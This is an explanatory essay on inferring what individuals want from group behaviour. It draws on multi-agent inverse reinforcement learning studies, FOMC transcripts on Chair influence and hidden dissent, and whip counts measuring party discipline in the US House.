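This result is compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that behaviour alone cannot separate what agents want from how they choose, because the QRE assumption specifies how the members choose. The result also requires each member's own reward to depend only on the state and that member's action. Freihaut and Ramponi show that if rewards can depend on any combination of the players' actions, one equilibrium reveals only what each action is worth on average, given what the others usually do. Villin and Dimitrakakis consider their restriction on rewards harmless because the state can record joint results such as a finished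 soup.

Inferring the values of larger teams takes far more data. Freihaut and Ramponi's bound on the number of observations grows with the number of joint actions, which is 25 for two chefs with five actions each and 625 for four.

### Tests on random games and Overcooked

Villin and Dimitrakakis' preferred method first estimates each group's policies from the record, then gives more probability to rewards under which those policies are close to a QRE. They first tried it on random three-player games with 512 states and hidden altruism levels between −5 and 5, using 200 recordings of 1,000 steps each.

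On a scale where random guessing scores 1, the error in the inferred altruism levels was 0.024 when the recordings covered all four possible trios from a pool of four players. It rose to 0.352 when all the recordings came from one trio, and the error in the players' own rewards became about seven times as large. Two earlier methods, which the researchers adapted to the altruism model but not to data from several groups, had errors of 0.855 and 3.313 on the same scale.

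A slower method, which computes the equilibrium for every candidate set of rewards, scored 0.059 with only one trio. This is surprisingly good, given the proof that one group leaves the rewards ambiguous. The likely reason is the prior, the researchers' assumptions about rewards before seeing any data, which can favour one explanation over another when the behaviour fits both. When they weakened the prior until almost any rewards were equally plausible, estimates of own rewards were no better than guessing.

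The kitchen has 3,420 states and three chefs, two of whom work each shift. One chef gets a point for delivering soup, another for cooking it, and the third for doing either. All three are selfish or slightly spiteful, with altruism levels between −0.25 and 0. After inferring each chef's own reward from 1,000 recordings, the researchers replaced one chef with an AI partner. The AI maximised the estimated own reward of the chef it replaced, plus a chosen altruism level times that of the remaining chef. The table shows the errors. The last column gives the difference between the remaining chef's results with this partner and with one that knew the true rewards, over the full range of altruism levels.

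| Method | Altruism levels | Own rewards | Remaining chef's results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step method, three pairs | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.025 |
| Two-step method, one pair | 0.076 | 0.225 | 0.330 |
| MAMQL (an earlier method), one pair | 0.080 | 0.330 | 0.450 |
| Copying the chefs' behaviour | – | – | 0.548 |

With three pairs, the researchers could make the AI partner as helpful or as hostile as they chose, even though none of the chefs the method learned from was helpful. With MAMQL's estimates, raising the partner's intended altruism did not help the remaining chef and sometimes left that chef worse off.

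Mistaking spite for a preference could lead an assistant to work against the person it is trying to help. Suppose a chef blocks the pot to annoy a colleague, and an observer concludes that the chef likes standing there. An assistant that wanted to please this chef would then help keep the pot blocked, and the chef, who actually wants soup, would get less of it.

The altruism estimates in the kitchen were less precise than their low error scores suggest. If random guessing means picking any level between −5 and 5, an error of 0.008 corresponds to a typical miss of at least 0.26, about as wide as the range of the chefs' true levels. So the estimates could show that the chefs were close to selfish, but probably not which chef was the most spiteful. This didn't affect the AI partner, because it used only the estimates of the chefs' own rewards.

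### Opponents and coordinated machines

Other methods replace the altruism model with different assumptions. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies two opponents in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. It assumes that the opponents play an exact quantal response equilibrium (QRE), that the observer knows how random their choices are, and that each payoff is a weighted sum of known features.

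If the players have $m$ and $n$ actions, their behaviour in a one-step game provides $m + n - 2$ equations. With five actions each, that is 8 equations, enough to determine at most eight feature weights, whereas a full table of payoffs would have 25 entries. When the equations don't determine the weights uniquely, Liao and colleagues compute a set that, with high probability, contains all the payoffs that fit the behaviour. They suggest applications such as price competition and network security. Their model would give wrong payoffs for a team, because it can't represent a gain that both players share.

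*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) also deals with this ambiguity. It points out that one fixed pair of policies may not determine the exact rewards, and aims only for rewards that lead to roughly the same strategic behaviour.

Snow and Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Multi-Agent Inverse RL for Identifying Pareto-Efficient Coordination*, ask whether a group of drones is Pareto efficient, as economists ask about couples. They do not assume an equilibrium, which is a different property. Two chefs who race for the same plate may be in equilibrium, each responding as well as possible to the other, although both would do better if they took turns.

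In their main example, the drones want to fly in certain ways while limiting how precisely a radar can track them as a group. This limit works like a household budget, with the radar's signal in place of prices and the drones' manoeuvres in place of purchases. Let $p_t$ be the signal at time $t$ and $x^i_t$ the manoeuvre of drone $i$. The behaviour passes the test if there are positive numbers $u^i_t$ and $m^i_t$ such that, for every drone and every pair of times $s$ and $t$,

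$$u^i_s - u^i_t \le m^i_t \, p_t \cdot (x^i_s - x^i_t).$$

Here $u^i_t$ is how much the drone values what it did at time $t$. The inequality means that if another manoeuvre would have used less of the limit at that time, the drone must value it less than the one it chose. Linear programming can check all the inequalities quickly, and if they hold, the numbers that satisfy them also provide a utility function for each drone, though not a unique one.

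However, each inequality involves only one drone, so drones that never communicate would also pass the test if each pursued a consistent goal within its own fixed share of the limit. Their behaviour would be efficient but uncoordinated. Snow and Krishnamurthy's simulations compared coordinated drones with drones that moved at random, which are much easier to distinguish from coordinated drones than these independent drones would be.

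They also built a detector for noisy measurements. It limits the chance of wrongly rejecting coordination, but not the chance of wrongly finding it. In the simulations, random drones looked more coordinated as the noise increased. When a group fails the test, a related number measures how far the group is from efficiency.

### Teams that are not in equilibrium

Real teammates may have wrong ideas about one another, especially when they have just met. *MA-UITD* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explicitly models each member's beliefs about the others. The method works from a fixed set of recordings and can handle continuous movement. The modelled beliefs could in principle be wrong or naive, but in practice Zhang and colleagues assume that each member predicts the others' behaviour as it appears in the recordings. They also assume that members usually choose the actions that look better to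 them. Together, these assumptions amount to a quantal response equilibrium (QRE).

The researchers claim only to find rewards compatible with the behaviour, which may not be the true ones. In simulations with continuous movement, the correlation between inferred and true rewards was 0.83 when two agents had to cover two landmarks together, but only 0.34 for an agent trying to keep another from reaching its target.

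Zhang and colleagues also applied the method to five pairs of mice that got a reward only when both went to the same place. One mouse in each pair had become a leader and the other a follower. The leaders' inferred rewards depended mostly on where they were, while the followers' depended more on being close to their partner. The researchers conclude that followers are motivated to stay close to leaders. But a follower might stay close because it expects the leader to go where the food is. The model allowed rewards to depend only on the animals' positions and the distance between them, so it could not distinguish wanting company from expecting food. Pairing the same follower with a less reliable leader would help distinguish the two.

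Regrouping can also fail when a teammate has wrong beliefs. Suppose Cleo is altruistic, with an own reward of 2 and an altruism level of 0.5, but hasn't noticed that Eli has little use for tomatoes. She expects him to gain 8 from one, as Dev did, so handing a tomato to either of them is worth 6 to her. An observer who assumes her expectations are correct gets $r + 8\lambda = 6$ for Dev and $r + 2\lambda = 6$ for Eli, and wrongly concludes that she has an own reward of 6 and an altruism level of 0.

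Villin and Dimitrakakis exclude this case by assuming that members know each other's rewards. They also assume people are equally altruistic towards everyone. But if Cleo cares about Dev and not about Eli, handing Eli a tomato is worth only 2 to her. The same calculation then gives an altruism level and an own reward of about 0.67 each, which is wrong for both partners.

Their two-step method tolerates some departure from equilibrium, but the experiments do not show how much, because they generated all their recordings from exact QREs. Liao and colleagues' method is less protected against such departures. If the opponents misjudge each other, more data will only narrow the set of payoffs around the wrong answer. One alternative is to study how the players learn. *DIML* (2026) uses records of players still adjusting to one another, but it infers the shared rules that turn their actions into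 payoffs, not what each player privately wants.

Workplaces with changing shifts regroup people naturally, but an observer can learn from this only if the records name who did what. Even then, regrouping can't reveal influences that follow a person from group to group. If the kitchen's manager has told Cleo to hand over every tomato, she will do so with Dev, Eli and everyone else. Her record will look like that of someone who loves handing over tomatoes and has no altruism. To find out what she wants, an observer would have to know about the instruction or see what she does when it no longer applies.

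## The US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets interest rates in the United States, debates before it acts, and the Federal Reserve later publishes what its members said. An observer can therefore read their stated reasons, whereas the reasons of teammates in a kitchen have to be guessed from what they did. At full strength the committee has 19 participants: seven governors in Washington, one of whom is the Chair, and the presidents of the twelve regional Federal Reserve Banks. Only twelve participants vote at a time, namely the governors, the New York president, and four of the other presidents, who take turns.

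Each meeting produces a decision, a list of votes for and against it, and a transcript of the discussion. The decision is usually a target for the federal funds rate, the interest rate banks charge each other for overnight loans. Judged by its decisions alone, the committee would look like a single decision-maker. Adding the votes would change little, because most are unanimous or nearly so. The transcripts show that members disagreed about the rate, and often why.

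### Votes and voiced preferences

Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, compared what members said with how they voted from 1989 to 1997, when Alan Greenspan was Chair. Voters dissented in 7.5 percent of official votes. The article originally reported that members disagreed with Greenspan's proposed interest rate about 30 percent of the time in discussion. Meade later corrected this to about 15 percent overall, with 11.8 percent for voters and 19.3 percent for non-voters. Members still disagreed more often in discussion than in official votes, but the gap was much smaller than the original figure suggested.

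The official vote also covered the committee's "bias", a statement about which way rates were more likely to move next. Voters disagreed with Greenspan's proposed bias 19.1 percent of the time, which means that many members who could have dissented over the rate or the bias did not.

The US Supreme Court showed a similar gap in the late 1800s. According to a study Meade cites, justices dissented in 40 percent of private conference votes but only 9 percent of official decisions.

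A member may have good reasons to argue for one rate and vote for another. The difference may be too small to be worth a public split, or the member may think that frequent dissents would weaken the Federal Reserve. Some members may feel they owe their support to the Chair, who has to defend the decision in Congress. Speaking up can also influence the next decision even if it doesn't change this one. In each case, the vote reflects the member's view of how a committee member should behave as well as their view of interest rates.

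Having a vote also seems to affect what members say. Non-voters disagreed with Greenspan's rate more often than voters did, but this could be because the voters included all the governors, who may think differently from the regional presidents. Baerg and Lowe, in *A Textual Taylor Rule*, likewise found that members due to vote expressed more consensus in the 2005 to 2008 transcripts. Because the regional presidents take turns voting, researchers can compare the same person with and without a vote, which separates the effect of having a vote from differences between people.

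### Coding 25 years of transcripts

*How Monetary Policy Is Made* (Howes, Dordal i Carreras and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of the committee's discussions. It covers 268 meetings from 1966 to 1990, with about 18 participants at each, and has 4,772 observations, each of one speaker at one meeting. At least two research assistants read each transcript, a third dealt with discrepancies, and the researchers made the final classifications.

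The researchers first recorded the rate each participant wanted. Some participants named a number, while others chose one of the options staff had set out before the meeting, and the researchers converted that choice into a number. This gave them a preferred rate in 3,008 cases. On average, about 18 percent of participants ended the discussion wanting a rate at least a quarter of a percentage point away from the one the committee chose, and about 10 percent wanted one at least half a point away.

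They then sorted each participant's reasons into six groups: inflation, output, international conditions, uncertainty, financial stability and everything else. A reason scored −1 if the speaker used it to argue for higher rates, 1 for lower rates and 0 for no change. In June 1976, for example, Paul Volcker scored 1 for output because he wanted to encourage business investment, and −1 for inflation because he was worried about it. He ended up in the middle, so his preferred rate alone would have looked like that of someone with no strong concerns either way.

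Finally, the researchers scored what speakers believed a change in interest rates would affect, from 1 (almost only output and jobs) to 5 (almost only prices). They gave a 1 to Governor Partee's argument in January 1975 that, with so much of the economy idle, extra demand would raise production and have almost no effect on inflation in the short run.

### Same goals, different beliefs

Commentators call committee members hawks if they tend to favour higher rates to control inflation, and doves if they tend to favour lower rates to protect jobs. Howes and colleagues argue that these labels, which sound like descriptions of values, mostly reflect beliefs about how the economy works.

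Suppose two members, Hana and Dov, both want inflation at its target and unemployment at its current level, and both dislike misses in proportion to their square. Inflation is heading for 2 points above target. If raising rates by $x$ points lowers inflation by $ax$ and raises unemployment by $bx$, each of them wants to minimise

$$(2 - ax)^2 + (bx)^2,$$

and the best rise is $x = 2a/(a^2 + b^2)$. Hana believes that a one-point rise lowers inflation by 1 point and raises unemployment by half a point, so she wants a rise of 1.6 points. Dov believes that it lowers inflation by half a point and raises unemployment by 1 point, so he wants a rise of only 0.8.

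An observer who assumed that Dov shared Hana's beliefs would have to explain his choice by his values. With a weight $w$ on the unemployment term, the best rise is $2a/(a^2 + wb^2)$, which equals 0.8 under Hana's beliefs if $w = 6$. The observer would conclude that Dov minds unemployment six times as much as Hana does, when they mind it equally. If new research then convinced Dov that Hana was right about the economy, he would want a rise of 1.6 points, but an assistant that had learned the false weight would still recommend 0.8 on his behalf.

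The transcripts fit this account in several ways. On average, doves expected rate changes to affect output more, relative to prices, than hawks did. A speaker whose score was one point closer to the "prices" end was about 9 percentage points more likely to cite inflation as a reason and 11 percentage points less likely to cite output. By contrast, the additional goals speakers mentioned, such as financial stability, did little to explain which rates they wanted.

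Howes and colleagues also found that hawks and doves responded almost identically to the staff's forecasts. For each extra point of expected inflation, hawks eventually wanted rates 1.69 points higher and doves 1.60. For expected growth, the responses were 0.25 for hawks and 0.26 for doves. Doves wanted rates about 0.2 points lower on average, and roughly half of that gap disappeared once the researchers took the speakers' reasons into account.

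However, equal responses are not evidence for beliefs over values, because differences in values alone can produce the same pattern. *The Power of the Federal Reserve Chair* (Riboni and Ruge-Murcia, 2020) describes a model committee whose members agree about the economy and the best inflation rate, and differ only in whether they would rather overshoot or undershoot that rate. These members also respond identically to inflation and output, and the hawks want rates higher by a constant amount.

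The case for beliefs therefore depends on what members said about the effects of rate changes, which the researchers could score in only 588 of the 4,772 observations. They also recorded which goals members mentioned, but not how much weight members gave them. The law gives everyone on the committee the same goals, so a member who privately cared more about jobs might never say so. Such a member might also argue that higher rates would destroy jobs, because that is the most persuasive case for keeping rates low.

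Some of the members' stated beliefs seem sincere, because they changed with the evidence. Members expected rate changes to affect output more when unemployment was high, as many economists would. In December 1968, Darryl Francis of the St. Louis bank cited a staff study in which slower money growth reduced inflation at little cost to output. By February 1970 he was citing new research from the same bank, in which faster money growth would raise output with almost no effect on inflation, a change that a fixed dislike of inflation would not explain.

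More recent forecasts also suggest that hawks and doves hold different beliefs. Since 2007, their short-run forecasts have been similar, but their estimates of long-run unemployment have often differed by as much as half a percentage point. A member who thinks unemployment can settle at 4 percent will see more room for low rates than one who thinks it can settle only at 4.5 percent. Nobody collected such estimates from members before 2007, so Howes and colleagues could not check whether hawks and doves also differed in this way during the period they studied.

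This matters for methods that infer values from what people talk about. Baerg and Lowe placed members on a scale from dove to hawk by counting their words about inflation and their words about output and unemployment. Votes would have been a poor measure, since members dissented in only 7 of 255 votes in the period studied, and one person cast 4 of those dissents. But Hana would talk more about inflation than Dov because she thinks rates can do more about it. Baerg and Lowe also found that presidents from districts with higher unemployment talked about unemployment more. These presidents might care more about it, feel a duty to represent their district, or know more about the problem.

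### How much the Chair's preference counts

Howes and colleagues measured each person's influence by estimating how closely the committee's decision followed the change in rates that the person wanted. They call this pass-through. When the Chair wanted a change one point larger, the committee's change was on average 0.82 points larger.

| Role | Pass-through |
|---|---|
| Chair | 0.82 |
| Governors and the New York president | 0.42 |
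| Other presidents with a vote | 0.39 |
| Presidents without a vote | 0.34 |

Pass-through resembles the bargaining weights that economists estimate for couples, but it also includes agreement that influence didn't cause. It is 0.34 for presidents without a vote, almost as high as for those with one. Presidents without a vote could still persuade others, but everyone had also read the same forecasts, so even a president whom everybody ignored would tend to want higher rates at the meetings where the committee raised them.

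Differences between members also lower each individual's figure. When the researchers averaged the preferences of everyone in a role at each meeting, pass-through rose to about 0.55 for both governors and voting presidents, and the gap between the voting presidents and the Chair was no longer statistically clear. The Chair probably had more influence than anyone else, but the figures don't show that the Chair had twice as much as all the governors together.

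### Proposals designed to pass

A high pass-through could also mean that the Chair follows the committee. A Chair who found out what the median member wanted and announced it as their own preference would have a pass-through of 1 but no power over the result. Riboni and Ruge-Murcia argue that something like this happens. They say the preferences members state in the transcripts, especially the Chair's, already allow for what the others will accept.

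In their model, the Chair makes a proposal and the committee votes on it. A change needs the support of the Chair and a majority, which has to include the median member. If the proposal fails, the median member may get to make a counter-proposal. This rarely happens, but the possibility limits what the Chair can propose. In the version that fits the data best, rates move by the smaller of the changes that the Chair and the median member want, and don't move if the two want opposite changes.

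Suppose the Chair wants a rate of 5.25 percent and the median member wants 4.50.

| Current rate | Chair decides alone | Chair needs the median member |
|---|---|---|
| 4.00 | 5.25 | 4.50 |
| 4.75 | 5.25 | 4.75 |
| 6.00 | 5.25 | 5.25 |

Riboni and Ruge-Murcia compared this model with one in which the Chair is a dictator and changes the rate whenever it is more than a quarter of a point from the Chair's ideal. They used data from 274 meetings from 1974 to 2008. The committee left rates unchanged at 53 percent of meetings, but the dictator model predicted less than 7 percent. The dictator model also predicted that about 60 percent of decisions would reverse the direction of the previous one, but only 3 percent did. The model with a median member predicted both figures much more accurately and fitted the data better under each of the five Chairs in the period.

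But the dictator model in this comparison assumes that the Chair's ideal rate jumps around from meeting to meeting and that the Chair doesn't mind changing course. According to Howes and colleagues, real members often asked for gradual changes. A Chair with complete control who preferred gradual change would also leave rates alone at many meetings and rarely reverse a change. The evidence therefore counts against this kind of dictator more than against a dominant Chair in general.

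The decisions also don't reveal which preference is the Chair's and which is the median member's. If the Chair wanted 4.50 and the median member wanted 5.25, the last column of the table would be the same. Riboni and Ruge-Murcia therefore cannot tell whether any of the Chairs was more hawkish or more dovish than the median member, even when their model is right.

Diaries, private letters or early instructions to staff might show what the Chair wanted before hearing from the others, which would help to decide between the two readings. If the Chair's proposals at meetings were regularly closer to the median member's position than these private wishes were, the Chair was accommodating the committee.

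Changes in membership offer another test. If new members shift the median but the Chair stays the same, a dominant Chair should keep proposing the same rates in the same economic conditions, while an accommodating one should move with the median. If a new Chair joins an otherwise unchanged committee, a large shift in decisions would suggest that the Chair is dominant. Both tests work best if each member's views stay the same, which is hard to guarantee when the economy is changing.

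The truth may lie in between. Riboni and Ruge-Murcia cite an estimate that Arthur Burns, Chair from 1970 to 1978, had 40 to 50 percent of the voting weight. They also describe a September 1977 meeting at which Burns's committee held several straw polls before passing a proposal by seven votes to five.

### The cost of dissent

Disagreeing with a decision makes members only slightly more likely to vote against it. In the transcripts from 1966 to 1990, preferring a rate one full percentage point further from the committee average raised a member's probability of dissent by about 6 percentage points. The Chair had a larger effect. Members were about 12 points more likely to dissent under William Miller than under William McChesney Martin, even after Howes and colleagues accounted for how much members disagreed with the decision.

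Members who dissented seemed to lose influence. Pass-through for a typical member was about 0.42, and each dissent in the previous four meetings reduced it by about 0.08, or almost 20 percent. Dissenting at least once in those meetings reduced it by about a third. When the researchers compared members with their own past records and allowed for how unusual their recent views had been, the reduction was still about a quarter but no longer statistically significant.

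The researchers favor the explanation that the Chair punishes dissenters by listening to them less. If so, a member may vote yes in order to be heard at the next meeting, and the vote shows little about which rate the member wanted. The researchers also offer a rival explanation, in which members dissent only once they can see that they have lost the argument for several meetings to come, so their influence would have fallen even if they had not dissented.

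The last months of a Chair's term could help separate these explanations. Howes and colleagues expect more dissent then, because a departing Chair has less time to punish anyone. If punishment is why dissenters lose influence, they should also lose less of it in those months. If they dissent because they have already lost the argument, the Chair's departure should matter only if it changes what the committee is likely to do.

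### Hidden dissent

Reading transcripts by hand is slow, so Tsang and Yang (2025), in *Agree to Disagree*, trained a language model to detect disagreement in meetings from 1976 to 2018. The model compares a voting member's words with the Chair's at the same meeting and estimates the probability that the member voted no. Tsang and Yang call this probability hidden dissent. In May 1998, for example, Cathy Minehan of the Boston bank argued for tighter policy to head off inflation, then voted to leave rates unchanged. Although the official vote counts her as agreeing, a score based on her words can reflect her reservations.

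The model predicted 84 percent of votes correctly on transcripts it had not seen in training. Only 6.9 percent of the votes were dissents, so a program that always predicted yes would get about 93 percent of the real votes right, and the model's accuracy alone is not impressive. A better reason to take the scores seriously is that they rose when inflation was high and unemployment was low, whereas official dissents had no clear relation to either.

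Tsang and Yang also studied what members disagreed about, using the forecasts members have submitted since 2007 and the interest rates they said they considered appropriate. Hidden dissent was higher at meetings where members differed more about the appropriate rate, but it was almost unrelated to how much they differed about the economic outlook. Tsang and Yang conclude that hidden dissent mainly reflects different policy preferences. Yet Hana and Dov also agree about where inflation is heading and disagree about the appropriate rate. The forecasts don't include what members think a rate change would do, so the result is consistent with differences in beliefs as well as differences in values.

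The scores measure how strongly a member disagrees but not in which direction. The record of Jerry Jordan, president of the Cleveland bank, suggests that direction can mislead anyway. He dissented for lower rates in October 1992 and for a larger increase in March 1994, so he would look like a dove and then a hawk. Both times he argued for a more systematic policy that the public would find credible, and the model gave him almost the same score, 0.82 and then 0.80.

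### Speaking for publication

Even members who expected privacy left things out. Howes and colleagues cite evidence that President Nixon pressed Burns to loosen policy before the 1972 election. Burns never described this pressure so directly in meetings. In January 1972 he told the committee that he would soon have to explain to Congress how the Federal Reserve was supporting the President's economic programme, which both parties backed. Howes and colleagues found only 215 explicit mentions of outside pressure in 25 years, and members who mentioned pressure from Congress or the President did not want clearly different rates. Either this pressure had little effect, or members who gave in to it offered economic reasons instead.

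In 1993, members learned that the Federal Reserve would publish full transcripts of their meetings after five years. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found that members then became less likely to dissent from the Chair, according to Riboni and Ruge-Murcia. Greenspan was Chair before and after, so a new Chair cannot explain the change. Howes and colleagues ended their study period in 1990 because they thought publication had made members less willing to express controversial views.

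Someone who combined transcripts from before and after 1993 could mistake this caution for agreement. Tsang and Yang's hidden dissent scores are lower in recent years than in 1980, when inflation was very high. Members may have disagreed less once inflation had fallen, or they may have learned to disagree less openly. The model can't be used to distinguish these explanations, because a member who hides a disagreement in both speech and vote looks the same in the data as one who agrees.

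## Roll-call votes in the US Congress

In the US House of Representatives, party leaders sometimes ask their members privately how they intend to vote on a bill, then try to persuade those who plan to vote against the party's position. Records of these answers survive from some years. Researchers can compare them with roll calls, the votes that the House records under each member's name, to see how much members' positions shifted after their leaders tried to persuade them.

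### Placing members on a line

Political scientists usually summarise a member's roll-call votes as an ideal point, a position on a line from liberal to conservative. The best-known estimates are the NOMINATE scores developed by Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal. As Meisels, Huang and Tang (2026) explain in *Estimating Consensus Ideal Points Using Multi-Source Data*, NOMINATE assumes that a member's probability of voting yes depends on how far her ideal point is from the bill and from the policy that will apply if the bill fails.

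Suppose the line is annual spending on a housing programme. Current spending is $20 billion, a bill would raise it to $40 billion, and a member called Ruth would like $28 billion. Her ideal point is $8 billion from current spending and $12 billion from the bill, so she prefers current spending. The halfway point, $30 billion, is the bill's cutting point. Members with ideal points above it prefer the bill, and members with ideal points below it prefer current spending.

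Real members are less predictable, so the models add random error. In a common version, a member with ideal point $x$ votes yes with probability

$$\sigma(ax + b),$$

where $\sigma$ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry model. In *The Issue-Adjusted Ideal Point Model* (2012), $a$ is the bill's polarity and $b$ its popularity. Nearly everyone votes yes on a very popular bill, whatever their ideal point. The cutting point is where $ax + b = 0$. If $a = 0.4$ and $b = -12$, it is 30, and Ruth votes yes 31 percent of the time.

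Researchers see only the votes, so they search for the ideal points and bill parameters that make those votes most likely. If Ruth usually votes yes on bills with cutting points below 28 and no on the rest, the best estimate of her ideal point is 28. With real votes the scale is arbitrary, so the results show where members stand relative to one another, not how many dollars they want to spend.

The formula doesn't account for party leaders or tactical motives, so the method treats every vote as the member's own view of the bill. For example, standard models rank the Squad, a group of left-wing House Democrats, as relatively moderate because its members sometimes vote against their own party's bills in protest.

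### A push of limited size

Each party in the House has whips, who count votes and persuade members to support the party's position. They can offer committee seats, speaking time and campaign money. Leaders can also punish members who resist. Democratic leaders refused to let Phil Gramm keep his seat on the Budget Committee after he resisted their pressure to oppose President Reagan's economic programme. This party discipline is a role constraint because it comes with belonging to the party in Congress.

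Canen, Kendall and Trebbi (2020), in *Unbundling Polarization*, model party discipline as pressure that can move a member only a limited distance. A whip earns a reward for each vote that goes the party's way, but moving a member further takes more effort, and beyond some distance the effort outweighs the reward. Whips also ignore members who would vote with the party anyway, so they change the votes only of members who are on the wrong side of the cutting point and within that distance of it.

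Suppose Ruth's party supports the housing bill and can move its members by up to $5 billion. Ruth is $2 billion below the cutting point, so she votes yes. A colleague who wants to spend $24 billion is $6 billion below it and votes no.

A model without parties would infer from this one vote that Ruth's ideal point is probably above 30. If her leaders push for higher spending on every bill, she will vote yes whenever the cutting point is below 33, just as a member with an ideal point of 33 would without any pressure. With enough votes, the model will estimate her ideal point as 33.

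Sam belongs to the other party and wants to spend $16 billion. His leaders can move members by up to $3 billion towards lower spending, so he votes like someone who wants to spend $13 billion. Ruth and Sam are really $12 billion apart but appear to be $20 billion apart, so party discipline accounts for 40 percent of the apparent gap.

If each party always pushes in the same direction, we cannot tell from roll calls alone whether Ruth is at 28 and gives in to pressure or is at 33 and votes as she likes. The political scientist Keith Krehbiel made a related objection to many studies of party power. Members of a party may vote together because they agree. Parties look strongest when their members are most alike, which is when leaders least need to pressure them.

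Evidence suggests that parties do more than bring like-minded people together. Cox and Poole, in *On Measuring Partisanship in Roll Call Voting*, tested whether a model without parties could produce the observed differences between Democratic and Republican votes. They found signs of party influence in all but one Congress from 1877 to 1999. Canen and colleagues also cite a study of politicians who served in the US House and then in the Confederate House during the Civil War. The same people voted very differently in the Confederate House, which had no parties.

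### Private answers before the vote

To measure party discipline, Canen and colleagues used whip counts, which are private tallies of how members say they will vote, taken before the whips try to change anyone's mind. The political scientist Lawrence Evans had collected these from party leaders' archived papers. The records cover Democrats from 1977 to 1986 and Republicans from 1977 to 1980. They include 340 bills, 238 of which Evans could match to a later House vote.

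Ruth supports bills with cutting points below 28 in a whip count, but votes for bills with cutting points below 33 on the House floor. Her whip-count answers show her own position, and the difference of 5 shows the pressure from her party. News or amendments can also change votes between the count and the roll call, so the method assumes that such events do not favour the leaders' side on average.

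On bills proposed by the majority party that had both a count and a vote, about 160 of its members supported the leaders at the count and 218 did so in the vote, which is the number needed for a majority of the 435-member House.

Canen and colleagues combined the counts with 5,424 roll calls to estimate the ideal points of 711 members. The table shows the distance between the middle Democrat and the middle Republican on the model's scale.

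| | 1977–78 | 1985–86 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between members' own positions | 1.395 | 1.698 |
| Extra gap from party discipline | 0.725 | 1.305 |
| Gap that a model without parties would find | 2.120 | 3.003 |
| Share due to party discipline | 34% | 43% |

Canen and colleagues attribute about 40 percent of the polarization in voting over the whole period to parties. By the figures in the table, party discipline also accounts for about two thirds of the increase in polarization. This fits the history of the House, where reforms in the 1970s gave leaders more control over committee seats and the agenda.

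The model's accuracy in predicting votes is not evidence for this split. It predicted 85.5 percent of individual roll-call votes correctly, while NOMINATE, which does not include party discipline, predicted 85.9 percent on a somewhat smaller set. The two models predict votes about equally well, although they imply different preferences for members.

The difference matters for predicting what would happen without whips. For the 1979 bill that implemented the Panama Canal Treaty, Canen and colleagues' model predicts 243 votes with party discipline and 180 without it, which would have defeated the bill. For a 1984 ban on aid to the Contras, a rebel force in Nicaragua, the model predicts 279 votes with discipline and 343 without it. Republican leaders opposed the ban, and many of their members were close to the cutting point. These predictions assume that the House would have voted on the same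 bills, although leaders who could not discipline their members would probably have written different ones.

### When both parties' leaders agree

In *Political Parties as Drivers of U.S. Polarization*, Canen, Kendall and Trebbi (2020) extended the analysis to the years 1927 to 2018. They found that party discipline had become more important, particularly since the 1970s, and accounted for around 65 percent of the polarization in roll-call voting in 2018.

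Whip counts from most of these years are less complete, so the longer study instead relies on the fact that the two parties' leaders sometimes vote the same way. When they do, both parties push their members in the same direction, which changes how far apart the two parties' members appear to be.

| Leaders' positions | Ruth votes like | Sam votes like | Apparent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's want more spending, Sam's want less | 33 | 13 | 20 |
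| Both want more spending | 33 | 19 | 14 |
| Both want less spending | 23 | 13 | 10 |

If both parties want more spending, Sam's party pushes him up by 3 instead of down by 3. The gap shrinks by 6, which is twice the size of that push. If both parties want less, the gap shrinks by 10, twice the size of the push from Ruth's party. An observer can therefore work out both pushes without any private answers. Subtracting the pushes, 3 and 5, from 20 gives the true gap of 12.

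This comparison could mislead if leaders agree mostly on subjects that divide their members less. Suppose there were no party pressure, and Ruth and Sam were 20 apart on housing but 12 apart on foreign aid. If their leaders disagreed about housing and agreed about foreign aid, the same calculation would wrongly attribute the difference of 8 to party discipline. The longer study's model has several dimensions, so members can hold different positions on different subjects. This reduces the problem, as long as the dimensions capture the subjects that matter.

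### How far to trust the answers

A private statement made before any pressure can distinguish a person's own position from the constraints of her role, provided the statement is honest. But a member of Congress might exaggerate her opposition to a bill to get a favour in return for her vote.

Evans gives several reasons to trust whip counts. Members deal with the whips repeatedly and have reputations to protect, leaders know their members' districts well, and leaders base important decisions on the results. He also argues that a member who says she will oppose a bill unless she gets a concession has in effect made that her position. A leader counting votes can rely on such an answer, but it would mislead an observer who wants to know what the member thinks of the bill. Canen and colleagues need to assume only that members are truthful on average.

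Unclear answers are a more serious problem. In about 30 percent of cases, members were undecided, did not respond or expected to be absent, and Canen and colleagues counted all of these as opposition. They had some reason to, because Evans found that members who disliked the party's position often avoided saying so. But the Democrats had roughly 240 to 290 members in these years, so 30 percent would be more than 70 people, compared with the 58 or so who moved to the leaders' side between the count and the vote. If some of the undecided members later decided on their own to support the bill, the estimate wrongly credits the whips with their support.

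Members may also anticipate party pressure. Someone who expects to give in eventually might say yes at the whip count, and the estimate would then miss some of the party's influence. Pressure from voters also affects whip counts. A member who privately likes a bill that her district hates may tell the whips no, which reflects her duties as a representative as well as her own views.

The estimate also depends on which votes the researchers include and when they assume that whips are active.

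| Version of the analysis | Share of polarization due to discipline |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 34–44% |
| Only votes on the final passage of bills | 42–50% |
| Only votes where the sponsor's party matches the model's guess about who proposed the measure | 41–49% |
| No party pressure on lopsided votes | 27–36% |
| Without votes that split northern and southern Democrats | 42–52% |

All these versions find a substantial effect, but they share the same treatment of unclear answers, so their agreement does not answer that objection.

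### Bills that never reach a vote

Leaders also shape the record by choosing which bills come to a vote. *Semantic Scaling* (2024) cites Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins's argument that parties prevent defections mainly this way.

Suppose one of Ruth's party colleagues wants to spend $38 billion on housing. On a bill with a cutting point of 36, the colleague would vote yes and Ruth would vote no, even with her party's push. If the leaders keep every such bill off the floor, the two members may vote identically for years, and a model will place them at the same point. Whip counts can sometimes reveal the difference, since leaders occasionally poll members on a bill and then drop it. Meisels and colleagues point to campaign platforms as another source, because candidates can raise whatever issues they like.

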